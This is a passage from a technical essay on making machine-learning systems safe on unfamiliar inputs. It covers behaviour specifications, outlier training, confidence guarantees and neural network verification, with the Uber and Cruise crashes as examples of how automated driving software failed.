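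The objection also assumes that someone knows the model would have handled the rejected inputs correctly, which usually requires labelled examples of such inputs. Once developers have enough examples to show that the model handles faint noise well, they can add faintly noisy images to the target population and adjust the check to accept them. Rejected inputs are a good source of these examples. Ferreira and colleagues' survey describes how companies store images from deployed systems so that people can label them later for retraining. Developers can then loosen the check as the evidence grows, although each change requires another test on the accepted inputs.

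Developers can also lose fewer correct outputs by rejecting probable errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. On the ordinary runway images, the internal monitor stopped about as many errors as the input monitor while reducing availability less than half as much. Under heavy noise, the internal monitor was almost useless. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the internal monitor. This makes sense if the first check is loose enough to let mild changes through, but the one in their experiment was not.

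## Specifying what a model should do with inputs nobody could test

Rules and detectors will let through some inputs unlike anything in the test. Developers can't measure the model's accuracy on inputs they don't have, but they can decide beforehand which outputs would be acceptable, write this down as a behaviour specification, and require the model to follow it.

### Why a random test misses rare inputs

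Suppose a certain anomaly, such as a traffic sign with a bird's nest in front of it, occurs once in 100,000 pictures. The chance that a test set of 10,000 randomly drawn pictures contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

More than nine in ten such test sets therefore contain no example. Testers would need about 300,000 pictures for a 95% chance of getting one, and a single example is not enough to estimate an error rate. Getting 100 examples would take about ten million labelled pictures. But a fleet that photographs a million signs a day would photograph the anomaly about ten times a day.

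A random test still gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, because the anomaly belongs to the population. But a model that gets this anomaly wrong every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to that rate, too little for any realistic test to reveal. The size of the increase also doesn't reflect how much harm the error does.

There may be many such anomalies. If 1,000 different kinds each occur once in 100,000 pictures, and never two in the same picture, then 1% of all pictures contain an anomaly. A test set of 10,000 pictures will contain about 100 anomalous ones, covering only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. About 90% of the anomalous pictures the model later receives will be of a kind missing from the test set.

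Testers who know about a rare kind of input can collect examples of it, for instance by photographing signs after a snowfall. Jöckel and colleagues warn that teams often don't list the factors that affect their pictures, so a test set can easily lack snow-covered signs. Teams can also add snow to pictures with software, but these pictures can't replace real ones in a test.

Nobody can collect a kind of input that nobody has thought of. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue that an operational design domain (ODD) can never describe every situation a vehicle will meet, because anything physically possible can happen. Engineers know what typically occurs on a motorway, but they may still overlook a cyclist who shouldn't be there. Unforeseen situations are considerably more likely in city traffic. Marko and colleagues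 conclude that highly automated vehicles have to cope with untested conditions.

### What a behaviour specification contains

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, studied how behaviour specifications could fit into ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. The standard assumes that engineers can completely specify what each component must do to be safe. Nobody can do this for a component that recognises pedestrians, so Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, which constrain the output without always determining it. If F(x) is the model's output for input x, a partial specification can have the form

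for every x: if x meets condition A, then x and F(x) together must meet condition B

A training set contains a finite number of examples, but a condition like this can apply to infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has photographed.

Salay and Czarnecki also calculated what share of the standard's methods depend on a specification, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, only about half of the testing and verification methods remain usable, even if engineers can interpret the model. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the model, as with a typical neural network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. A partial specification would presumably make fewer methods usable than a complete one.

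Developers can write several kinds of requirement:

- Abstain on certain inputs. A traffic-sign recogniser must not name a sign when the picture is completely black.
- Keep the answer unchanged when the input changes in a stated way, which is called invariance. If g is the change, the requirement is F(g(x)) = F(x). For example, a pedestrian must still count as a pedestrian when the whole picture moves one pixel to the right.
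- Keep the output within bounds, or make it monotonic, meaning that it moves in only one direction as an input increases. A program that estimates a car's stopping distance must never give a negative number, or a shorter distance for a higher speed when everything else is equal.
- Satisfy necessary or sufficient conditions for a label. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall.
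- Do at least as well as people on degraded images. A model must recognise a car through frost if people can.
- Take a stated default action. A driverless car that loses its camera picture must come to a controlled stop.

Equivariance is a more general form of invariance in which a specified change to the input must produce a specified change in the output. If software mirrors a picture of a "keep left" sign, the model's answer should change to "keep right". A developer who required invariance under mirroring would be requiring the model to answer "keep left" for both pictures, which is wrong for the mirrored one.

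The height limit for pedestrians is a necessary condition, so it can only rule objects out. Salay and Czarnecki also give an example of a sufficient condition, which can only rule objects in. An object meets it by having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. Someone in a wheelchair doesn't meet this condition but may still be a pedestrian. Both conditions have exceptions, such as a performer on stilts for the first and a mannequin for the second, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that they are very likely to hold. A car can still use the height limit when its pedestrian detector is unsure, by treating every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. This produces many false alarms but rules out lorries.

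In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) recommend that a model's requirements include limits on its outputs and how it should respond to problems with robustness or generalisation. This makes its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs part of the design from the start.

### Using people as the standard

An invariance requirement has to state how large a change the model must tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set this limit by experiment. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

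Hu and colleagues first needed a way to measure the size of a change to an image. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how good a changed image looks compared with the original, where 1 means no loss. They defined the visual change as 1 − VIF, or as 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. The settings of image-editing software are a poor measure because the same increase in brightness can hide an object in a bright picture and reveal one in a dark picture.

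About 2,000 people then looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The pictures included originals and versions altered in eight ways, such as with frost, blur and noise. Hu and colleagues grouped the pictures by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost on ImageNet photographs, accuracy dropped at a visual change of 0.84, while people's answers stayed consistent up to 0.91.

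This gives two requirements for a model that recognises cars through frost:

- With a visual change of up to 0.84, its accuracy must be at least as high as on the original pictures.
- With a visual change of up to 0.91, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does under very small changes. Testers can check this without knowing the correct answers.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came very close, such as ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell only from 99.57% on the original ImageNet pictures to 99.07% with frost. Others did much worse, and one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. The test is so strict that a model with no measured drop in accuracy would still fail, because the margin of error would allow for a small one.

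Each limit applies only to one task, type of image and type of change. On the small, blurry CIFAR-10 photographs, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a developer who switches to a very different camera may have to repeat the experiment. The limits may be too lenient for driving, since people may cope with worse pictures when they can look for longer than a fifth of a second. The method covers only changes that somebody has named and can simulate, so it doesn't help with a new class of object.

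### Five pictures for a traffic-sign recogniser

Suppose a driverless car uses a recogniser for German traffic signs to choose its speed. Its developers might write the following specification.

| Picture | Expected output | System's action | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 30 km/h sign | "30 km/h limit" | Drive at no more than 30 km/h | Measure accuracy on a representative test set |
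| Snow-covered sign | The usual answer if people can still recognise the sign, otherwise "unreadable sign" | Obey the sign, or use the lower of the current limit and the limit on the map | Add artificial snow to labelled pictures, compare the model with people, and photograph real signs in winter |
| Unknown sign | "Unknown sign" | Don't speed up, and save the picture for the engineers | Leave some types of sign out of the training set and test the model on them |
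| Black image | "No image" | Report a camera fault, then use another sensor or stop where it is safe | Run the model on a black image and on many very dark ones |
| Sign on a poster | "No valid sign" | Ignore it | Put up posters beside a test track, some showing exact copies of real signs |

Only the clear sign needs a representative test. For a given image size there is only one completely black image, so a single run shows what the model does with it. There are far too many very dark images to run the model on all of them.

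The check for unknown signs is weaker than it looks, because testers can leave out only signs they already have, and a sign designed next year may look much more like a familiar one than those do.

Two reasonable requirements can conflict when snow covers part of a sign. If snow hides the left side of the 8 on an 80 km/h sign, the number looks like 30. A rule that snow must never change the model's answer requires "80", but a rule that the model must read signs as well as people do allows "30", because most people would read it that way. The developers have to decide which rule takes priority. Stop signs are easier because no other German sign is octagonal, so the shape identifies one even when snow covers the word.

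The recogniser may be unable to meet the specification for the poster. If it receives only a cropped picture of the sign, a real sign and a good photograph of one can have identical pixels, but the specification requires different outputs for them. The car has to use other information, such as the sign's surroundings or a map. Salay and Czarnecki list constraints from context as one type of partial specification, and mention that a "pedestrian" in a shop window may be a mannequin.

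### The argument for assurance without a representative test

The case for behaviour specifications has three premises:

1. Some of the inputs that a deployed model will receive can't be sampled for a test.
2. People can state acceptable behaviour for such inputs without knowing exactly what they will be.
3. Developers can build this behaviour into the system and check that it is there.

If all three are true, developers can have some assurance about a model's behaviour without a representative test. Jöckel and colleagues write that a learned component's behaviour on previously unseen inputs "cannot be fully assured". This is compatible with the argument, which supports only the claim that the model will comply with its specification. For example, a recogniser could correctly report every unknown sign as unknown, but the car still wouldn't have the sign's meaning.

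A model can also meet a specification and still be useless. A model that answers "stop" to every picture satisfies every invariance requirement, and one that never answers never gives a wrong label. Developers therefore still need ordinary tests of accuracy and coverage.

Whether developers can build in and check the behaviour depends on training and verification methods. The other two premises seem to conflict, because inputs are hardest to sample when nobody has thought of them, but a specification has to describe the inputs it covers.

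A specification can cover inputs nobody could test by describing a set of inputs without listing its members. For example, "The estimated stopping distance must never be negative" applies to every possible input, including ones nobody can imagine. However, a requirement this broad rules out only absurd outputs. "Snow must not change the answer" is much more useful but covers only snow. Writing a stricter requirement for the output generally takes more knowledge of the input.

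Salay and Czarnecki make a related distinction between known unknowns, which are new inputs similar enough to known ones that software can compute the right answer, and unknown unknowns, which are all other new inputs. A labelled picture with added snow is a known unknown. Invariance covers known unknowns well. For unknown unknowns, they suggest searching for cases near the edge of a class, detecting novelty during operation and taking emergency action, or arguing that safety-relevant inputs are very unlikely to be unknown unknowns. That last argument is hard to make convincingly because it requires evidence about inputs nobody has thought of.

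### Describing pedestrians in pixels

A more technical objection is that the terms in a formal specification must refer to something, and an image contains only pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They can write their sufficient condition for a pedestrian in formal logic, using terms such as "leg", "arm", "torso" and "connected". But nobody can define a leg in pixel values any better than they can define a pedestrian. To check whether a picture meets the condition, developers would need a leg detector, which they would have to train on examples. The detector's errors would affect the check.

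Salay and Czarnecki respond by allowing a wider range of specification languages. For example, a model of the body as connected parts expresses the same idea as the formula, and software can compare it with an image. Such a model makes the condition easier for people to inspect, but it still depends partly on training data.

Many requirements don't have this problem because they don't refer to what the picture shows. For example, shifting an image by one pixel and checking that an output lies within bounds are both exact operations on numbers. Hu and colleagues avoid defining a car by letting people decide which pictures show one.

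Developers can also replace a requirement they can't define with a stricter one they can define. Salay and Czarnecki note that nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" and meet it with radar, laser sensors and ordinary programming. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. This works when the car can avoid every obstacle, but not when it has to hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which one is a person.

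Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, list specifiability among seven main challenges in certifying safety-critical systems that use machine learning. But Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that ordinary software rarely has complete formal specifications either. Most are informal and cover only part of the behaviour, and programmers still find them useful. Programmers could in principle complete such a specification when a dispute arises, but for many learned tasks they could not, because people disagree about what a correct answer is.

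The grounding problem therefore narrows the claim that people can state acceptable behaviour in advance. The claim still holds for requirements about measurable changes and outputs, but it is doubtful for a requirement such as "say 'unknown' if the picture contains an unknown sign", because checking whether that requirement applies is as hard as the original task.

### When waiting is dangerous: the Uber crash in Tempe

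Abstaining is not always a safe response to an input that a model can't interpret. In a moving car, abstaining could mean handing over to a person or braking hard, and either can be dangerous.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software kept changing its classification of her, as this simplified timeline shows.

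| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
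| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions. But whenever the object's classification changed, the software ignored those positions and started again, losing the evidence that something was moving across the road. It also treated every object classified as "other" as stationary.

The software did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. In emergencies that called for hard braking, it was programmed to wait for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, braking within the permitted limits could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only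 a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The car had been about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at 44.8 mph. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², reaching that rate at 5 m/s³. Within these limits, and ignoring any delay, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. The system detected the object early enough for the car to stop, but lost that time because of its rules for objects with unstable classifications.

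The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of its operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber relied on the operator as its fallback but did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

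After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. This is close to an invariance requirement, since a change of label alone should no longer erase the record of an object's movement. Nobody needs to know what the object is to write this rule, which supports the claim that people can specify behaviour for unidentified inputs. Uber could also have written the rule before the crash. A pedestrian crossing a city street outside a crosswalk is easy to imagine, but the NTSB found that the design did not account for one.

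Uber also allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permit to make a collision less severe, even when braking can't prevent it. The crash shows why "abstain" is an incomplete specification for a moving vehicle. The car keeps moving while its classifier doesn't name an object, so the developers have to specify what the car does in the meantime.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, propose specifying what the whole system should do. If S is a set of states known to be safe, a car that starts emergency braking in S must end in S. This doesn't require a label for every object, but the car must still locate the objects and determine whether its current state is in S.

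### Defaults that don't fit the situation: the Cruise collision

A default action suits the situations its designers had in mind but may do harm in others. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

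Most of what the public knows about the technical causes comes from investigators Cruise hired, who were less independent than the NTSB. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The safety researcher Koopman (2024) based his analysis on the resulting report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

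Exponent found that the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report that the taxi made afterwards. It failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

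Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor side impact, because a car that stays in its lane can block traffic or cause another crash, but it is terrible when somebody is under the car. The default depended on a diagnosis of the accident, and that diagnosis was wrong in the kind of unusual situation that defaults are supposed to cover.

One reply is to make the action depend on what the system has established, rather than on its best guess about what happened. For example, the specification could require a car to stay where it is after any collision until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath or directly in front of it. An engineer could write this rule without imagining one car throwing a pedestrian under another. They would only have to recognise that moving after a collision is dangerous if the car has lost track of a person.

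A fair criticism of the reply is that such a rule is much easier to write after an accident than before it. The rule could also leave a car in the road until somebody arrives, if the car wrongly detects a collision or has no sensor covering the area underneath it. The grounding problem also returns, because "nobody is underneath" is a statement about people rather than pixels or distances. Requiring that a sensor detect no object of any kind under the car would be stricter and measurable, but more cars would then stay stopped because of objects such as plastic bags.

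No single default is safe in every situation. Staying still after a collision is dangerous if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, and an exception for railway crossings doesn't cover a burning lorry in the next lane. Developers can add exceptions as they think of them, or let a remote operator override the default if one is available in time.

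## Building in the specified behaviour and checking it

A behaviour specification has no effect until developers build it into the model or the software around it. Ordinary code is enough for some requirements. If a program must never report a negative stopping distance, one line of code can turn every negative result into an error message, whatever the input was. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue of assessment methods from a German Fraunhofer institute, gives a similar example. If a model estimates a pedestrian's speed at 35 km/h, the software should flag the estimate as dubious and have a second unit check it.

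Ordinary code can't enforce a requirement that depends on what a picture shows, such as answering "unknown sign" when shown an unknown sign. Developers have to train the model to meet it and then check whether the training worked.

### Training on outliers

One method, outlier exposure, includes OOD examples in the training data and trains the model to be uncertain about them. It adds a second term to the loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

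loss = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the usual one, averaged over familiar inputs x with correct labels y. The second is an average over outliers x′, weighted by α. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target. For an outlier, the target u gives each of the K labels probability 1/K.

With three labels, an outlier adds least to the loss when the model gives each label a probability of one third, which adds log 3, or 1.10. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 add 3.08, so training discourages confident answers to outliers. The model still has only its three labels, so the system also needs a rule to abstain when confidence is low.

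As part of a wider criticism of OOD detectors, Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using a separate image collection as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most of their test sets, but not on handwritten digits, probably because these look so different from photographs. It also made the network less accurate on ordinary images and reduced accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift.

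This is probably because the network learned to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly. A specification might require a model both to abstain on new classes and to recognise familiar objects in snow. Outlier exposure can make the model better at the first and worse at the second, so developers need to test both.

Developers can also generate outliers instead of collecting them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixels at random, then blurring the result. Half of the images in each training step were noise. Networks trained this way were still very confident about some images close to the noise images. The second version of the method therefore searched around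 each noise image for the image that made the network most confident, and trained on that one. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second version reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, while the error on the original task stayed about the same. But the original task doesn't include shifted images, on which Li and colleagues found the large loss of accuracy.

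### An extra class for everything else

A classifier can also have an extra label, "none of these", trained on outliers. The model can then abstain by predicting that label, without a confidence threshold.

Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not well for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes the network was supposed to recognise.

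A collection with more than two kinds of outlier would cover more cases. But Li and colleagues argue that the examples must represent the outliers that will occur later, which is often unrealistic. In automated driving, for instance, each unfamiliar input may differ from the last. The developers of a traffic-sign recogniser could fill the extra class with foreign signs, advertisements and stickers. The recogniser would then probably reject other foreign signs, but it might still mistake a redesigned German speed-limit sign for one it was trained to recognise.

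### Making the default answer a cautious one

Developers may be able to get some caution without any outliers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's predictions often drift towards one constant output as its inputs become less like the training data. This output is usually close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best answer the network could give if it had to ignore its input:

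f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, the optimal constant gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, the optimal constant is the average of the training answers.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and several types of network. The shifts included noise, blur, sketches of familiar objects, and product reviews by different customers. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new data from the training data. It scored 0.5 if it couldn't tell them apart and 1 if it separated them perfectly. The network's predictions were generally closer to the constant when this score was higher.

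Each layer of a network multiplies the values it receives by learned weights and typically adds numbers called biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs tend to match the weights poorly, so the signal from the input shrinks as it passes through the layers and the biases increasingly determine the output. They measured this shrinking in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified kind of network.

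Because the constant depends on the loss, developers can try to choose a loss that makes it a cautious action. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and for abstaining, and the system took the action with the highest predicted reward. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label −4 and abstention 0. Each class makes up a tenth of the images, so always naming the same class earns on average

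0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining gives a reward of 0, so a network whose predictions reach the constant will abstain. An ordinary classifier's predictions move towards a probability of 10% for every label, but it still outputs a single label.

Kang and colleagues compared the reward network with a classifier on four datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images shifted further from the training data, the reward network abstained more often and did increasingly better than the classifier, which almost never abstained. This comparison gives the reward network an advantage, because in practice developers would usually have the classifier abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. A classifier with a threshold tuned using the shifted data did best, but its lead over the reward network was fairly small. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably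 not the best available.

The mix of training labels also affects the constant. Suppose 95% of the slides used to train a pathology model contain no tumour. With the same rewards, always answering "no tumour" earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, more than abstaining does. The model would therefore tend towards "no tumour" on an unreadable slide, which is the most dangerous answer. The penalty for a missed tumour would have to exceed 19 before abstention became the better constant. But with a penalty of 19, the model should answer "no tumour" only when it is more than 95% sure, so it would also abstain on more of the ordinary slides. Training on equal numbers of slides with and without tumours would make such a high penalty unnecessary.

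Predictions don't always drift towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a network, its predictions moved further from the constant. When networks estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, blur moved the estimates towards the constant, but noise in scattered pixels moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

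They don't yet know how to predict when the drift will occur. Their experiments also focused on covariate shift, where a correct label still exists. Inputs from a new class can match the learned weights well. For example, one of Li and colleagues' networks confidently labelled some dogs as trucks. Choosing a cautious constant takes little effort and may help, but developers can't assume that it will work for a kind of input they haven't tested.

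### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict this drift. It concerns networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line.

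Suppose we multiply an input by a growing number α. Beyond some point, the input remains in a single region that extends to infinity. If the logits for two classes there are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, the first grows faster:

| α | First logit | Second logit | Confidence in the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 7 | 4 | 95% |
| 50 | 16 | 7 | 99.99% |

The model's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves further from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition that practically all trained networks should meet. Rejecting low-confidence inputs can't help, because these inputs have very high confidence.

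The two findings are compatible because the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far a picture can get from the training data, and the shifted photographs in Kang and colleagues' experiments stayed within that range. The theorem matters more for models that use measurements, where a faulty sensor might report a pressure of 10 as 10,000. A simple range check would stop that reading before it reached the model.

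### Guaranteeing low confidence

A different design can guarantee low confidence far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier with estimates of how common an input is among familiar data, p_in(x), and among outliers, p_out(x). With M labels, the probability of label y is

p(y|x) = [p_in(x) · c(y|x) + λ · p_out(x) / M] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

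Here c(y|x) is the classifier's own probability and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, but the input is 99 times as common among outliers as among familiar data. The combined probability is (0.98 + 99 × 0.1)/100, or about 0.11, which is close to the 0.1 that "cat" would get if all ten labels were equally likely.

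Each density is a sum of bell curves, and the theorem requires the curves for outliers to be wider than those for familiar data. Far from the training data, the narrow curves fall towards zero much faster than the wide ones, so every label's probability approaches 1/M. Meinke and Hein derive a distance from the training data beyond which no label's probability can exceed 1/M by more than a chosen margin. They also calculate an upper limit on confidence that holds for every input within a given distance of a particular image.

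They tested this with images of random noise. Around each image, they took a region in which their model's confidence provably stayed below 1.1/M, where M is the number of labels (11% for ten labels). They then searched the same regions for images to which other OOD methods assigned high confidence. Each of the other methods failed on at least one dataset, even though noise should be easy to recognise.

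The guarantee doesn't cover inputs closer to the training data, unless they lie in a region for which someone has calculated a low limit. A photograph of a new class can easily fall outside the guarantee, because the distance depends on pixel values rather than on what the picture shows. The method also leaves the classifier's choice of label unchanged, so the system still needs a rule for what to do when the model labels an image "cat" with 11% confidence.

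### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification can prove properties of a network's output other than a limit on confidence. A verification tool takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement for the output. It tries to prove that the requirement holds for every input in the set, or to find an input for which the output violates it.

A standard example is ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One well-known property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers express "directly ahead" and "approaching" as ranges for the five numbers, which contain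 far too many combinations to test one by one.

A much smaller network shows how such a proof works. It has one input x and two ReLU neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is y = a + b. The output must not exceed 1.5 for any x from −1 to 1.

1. The tool calculates limits for each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the requirement, because the calculation ignores the fact that a and b can't both be 1.
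2. The tool splits the range at x = 0. From 0 to 1, b is always 0, so y is at most 1.
3. From −1 to 0, a is always 0, so y is again at most 1. Together the two parts cover the whole range, which proves the requirement.

In a larger network, each neuron that can be either zero or positive may require another split, so the number of cases can double with each one. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. Good tools avoid most splits by calculating tighter limits.

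### What verification tools can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on the same problems. The ACAS Xu benchmark combined ten properties with the 45 networks to give 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first worked on these problems, some took days and others never finished. Across all the benchmarks in the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

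Some benchmarks use the kinds of requirement described in the previous section. For one of them, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of the benchmark's properties require the output to be monotonic, and others require it to stay within a certain range when the inputs are within given ranges.

Many of the image properties are much more modest and require the network to keep its label when every pixel value changes by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that developers trained to make such proofs easier. The table shows results for three of them, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per proof. Pixel values range from 0 to 255.

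| Image collection | Largest change to a pixel value | Correct | Correct with proof | Tool ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Most people wouldn't notice a change of 2 in 255, and it is far smaller than the change snow or fog makes. Making the networks easier to verify also reduced their accuracy. An ordinary network in one of the experiments described earlier got 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images right.

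The competition includes one network with 138 million parameters, but its properties still concern small changes to particular images. The two vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Most language models are also transformers, but they are vastly larger.

A proof about small changes to an image covers infinitely many new inputs, but all of them closely resemble an image the developers already have. The ACAS Xu property covers a range of situations, which is much closer to what a behaviour specification needs. This is possible because the network's five inputs have clear physical meanings, whereas nobody can state "a pedestrian ahead" as ranges of pixel values.

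One benchmark partly gets around this problem by placing a second network in front of a digit classifier. The second network turns a few numbers into slanted versions of a digit, so the tool can prove that the classifier recognises every version the second network can produce. Whether the proof applies to real handwriting depends on how well the second network imitates it.

Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding can matter when an output is very close to the limit. The competition's organisers would eventually like tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

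### Tests that don't need a representative sample

Where developers can't prove that a model will behave as specified, they have to test it. Tests can show whether the model does what the specification requires on particular kinds of input. Developers can't use these tests to estimate how often the model will fail in use, because the test inputs don't occur in the same proportions as they do in use.

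Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to begin by listing the kinds of outside input that could do serious harm. Their examples include a person on a conveyor belt and a user who speaks to a voice assistant in an unexpected language, which could make it order a product by mistake. For each kind, developers record what the system should do, how reliably and quickly it must detect the input, and which data they will use to test this. If they can't describe the inputs well enough, they add data from related applications.

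The test data determine which behaviour a test checks. Ladner and colleagues describe a network for German traffic signs that correctly classified 96.5% of German test images, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones. The foreign test sets contained only types of sign that also exist in the German data, so the Chinese set covered 15 of 58 types. The results therefore show how well the network works under covariate shift. To find out whether a recogniser outputs "unknown sign" when it should, developers would need to test it on the other 43 Chinese types.

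Developers can also create faults artificially, for example by adding noise, covering part of an image or distorting it. Poretschkin and colleagues want them to state the highest level of each fault at which the model must still work, and to set a performance target. Above that level, the system should intercept the input. The test faults must differ enough from those used in training. A model trained on images turned by 90 degrees, for instance, may still fail on images turned by 45 degrees.

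Inputs that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. Poretschkin and colleagues propose an extrapolation test, in which developers divide their own data into parts that differ in some important way, such as by label or statistical properties. They set one part aside, retrain the same model on the rest, and check whether the detection method recognises the part they set aside as unfamiliar. Developers can use the same procedure to check any other behaviour they have specified for unfamiliar inputs.

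### Comparing answers to altered inputs

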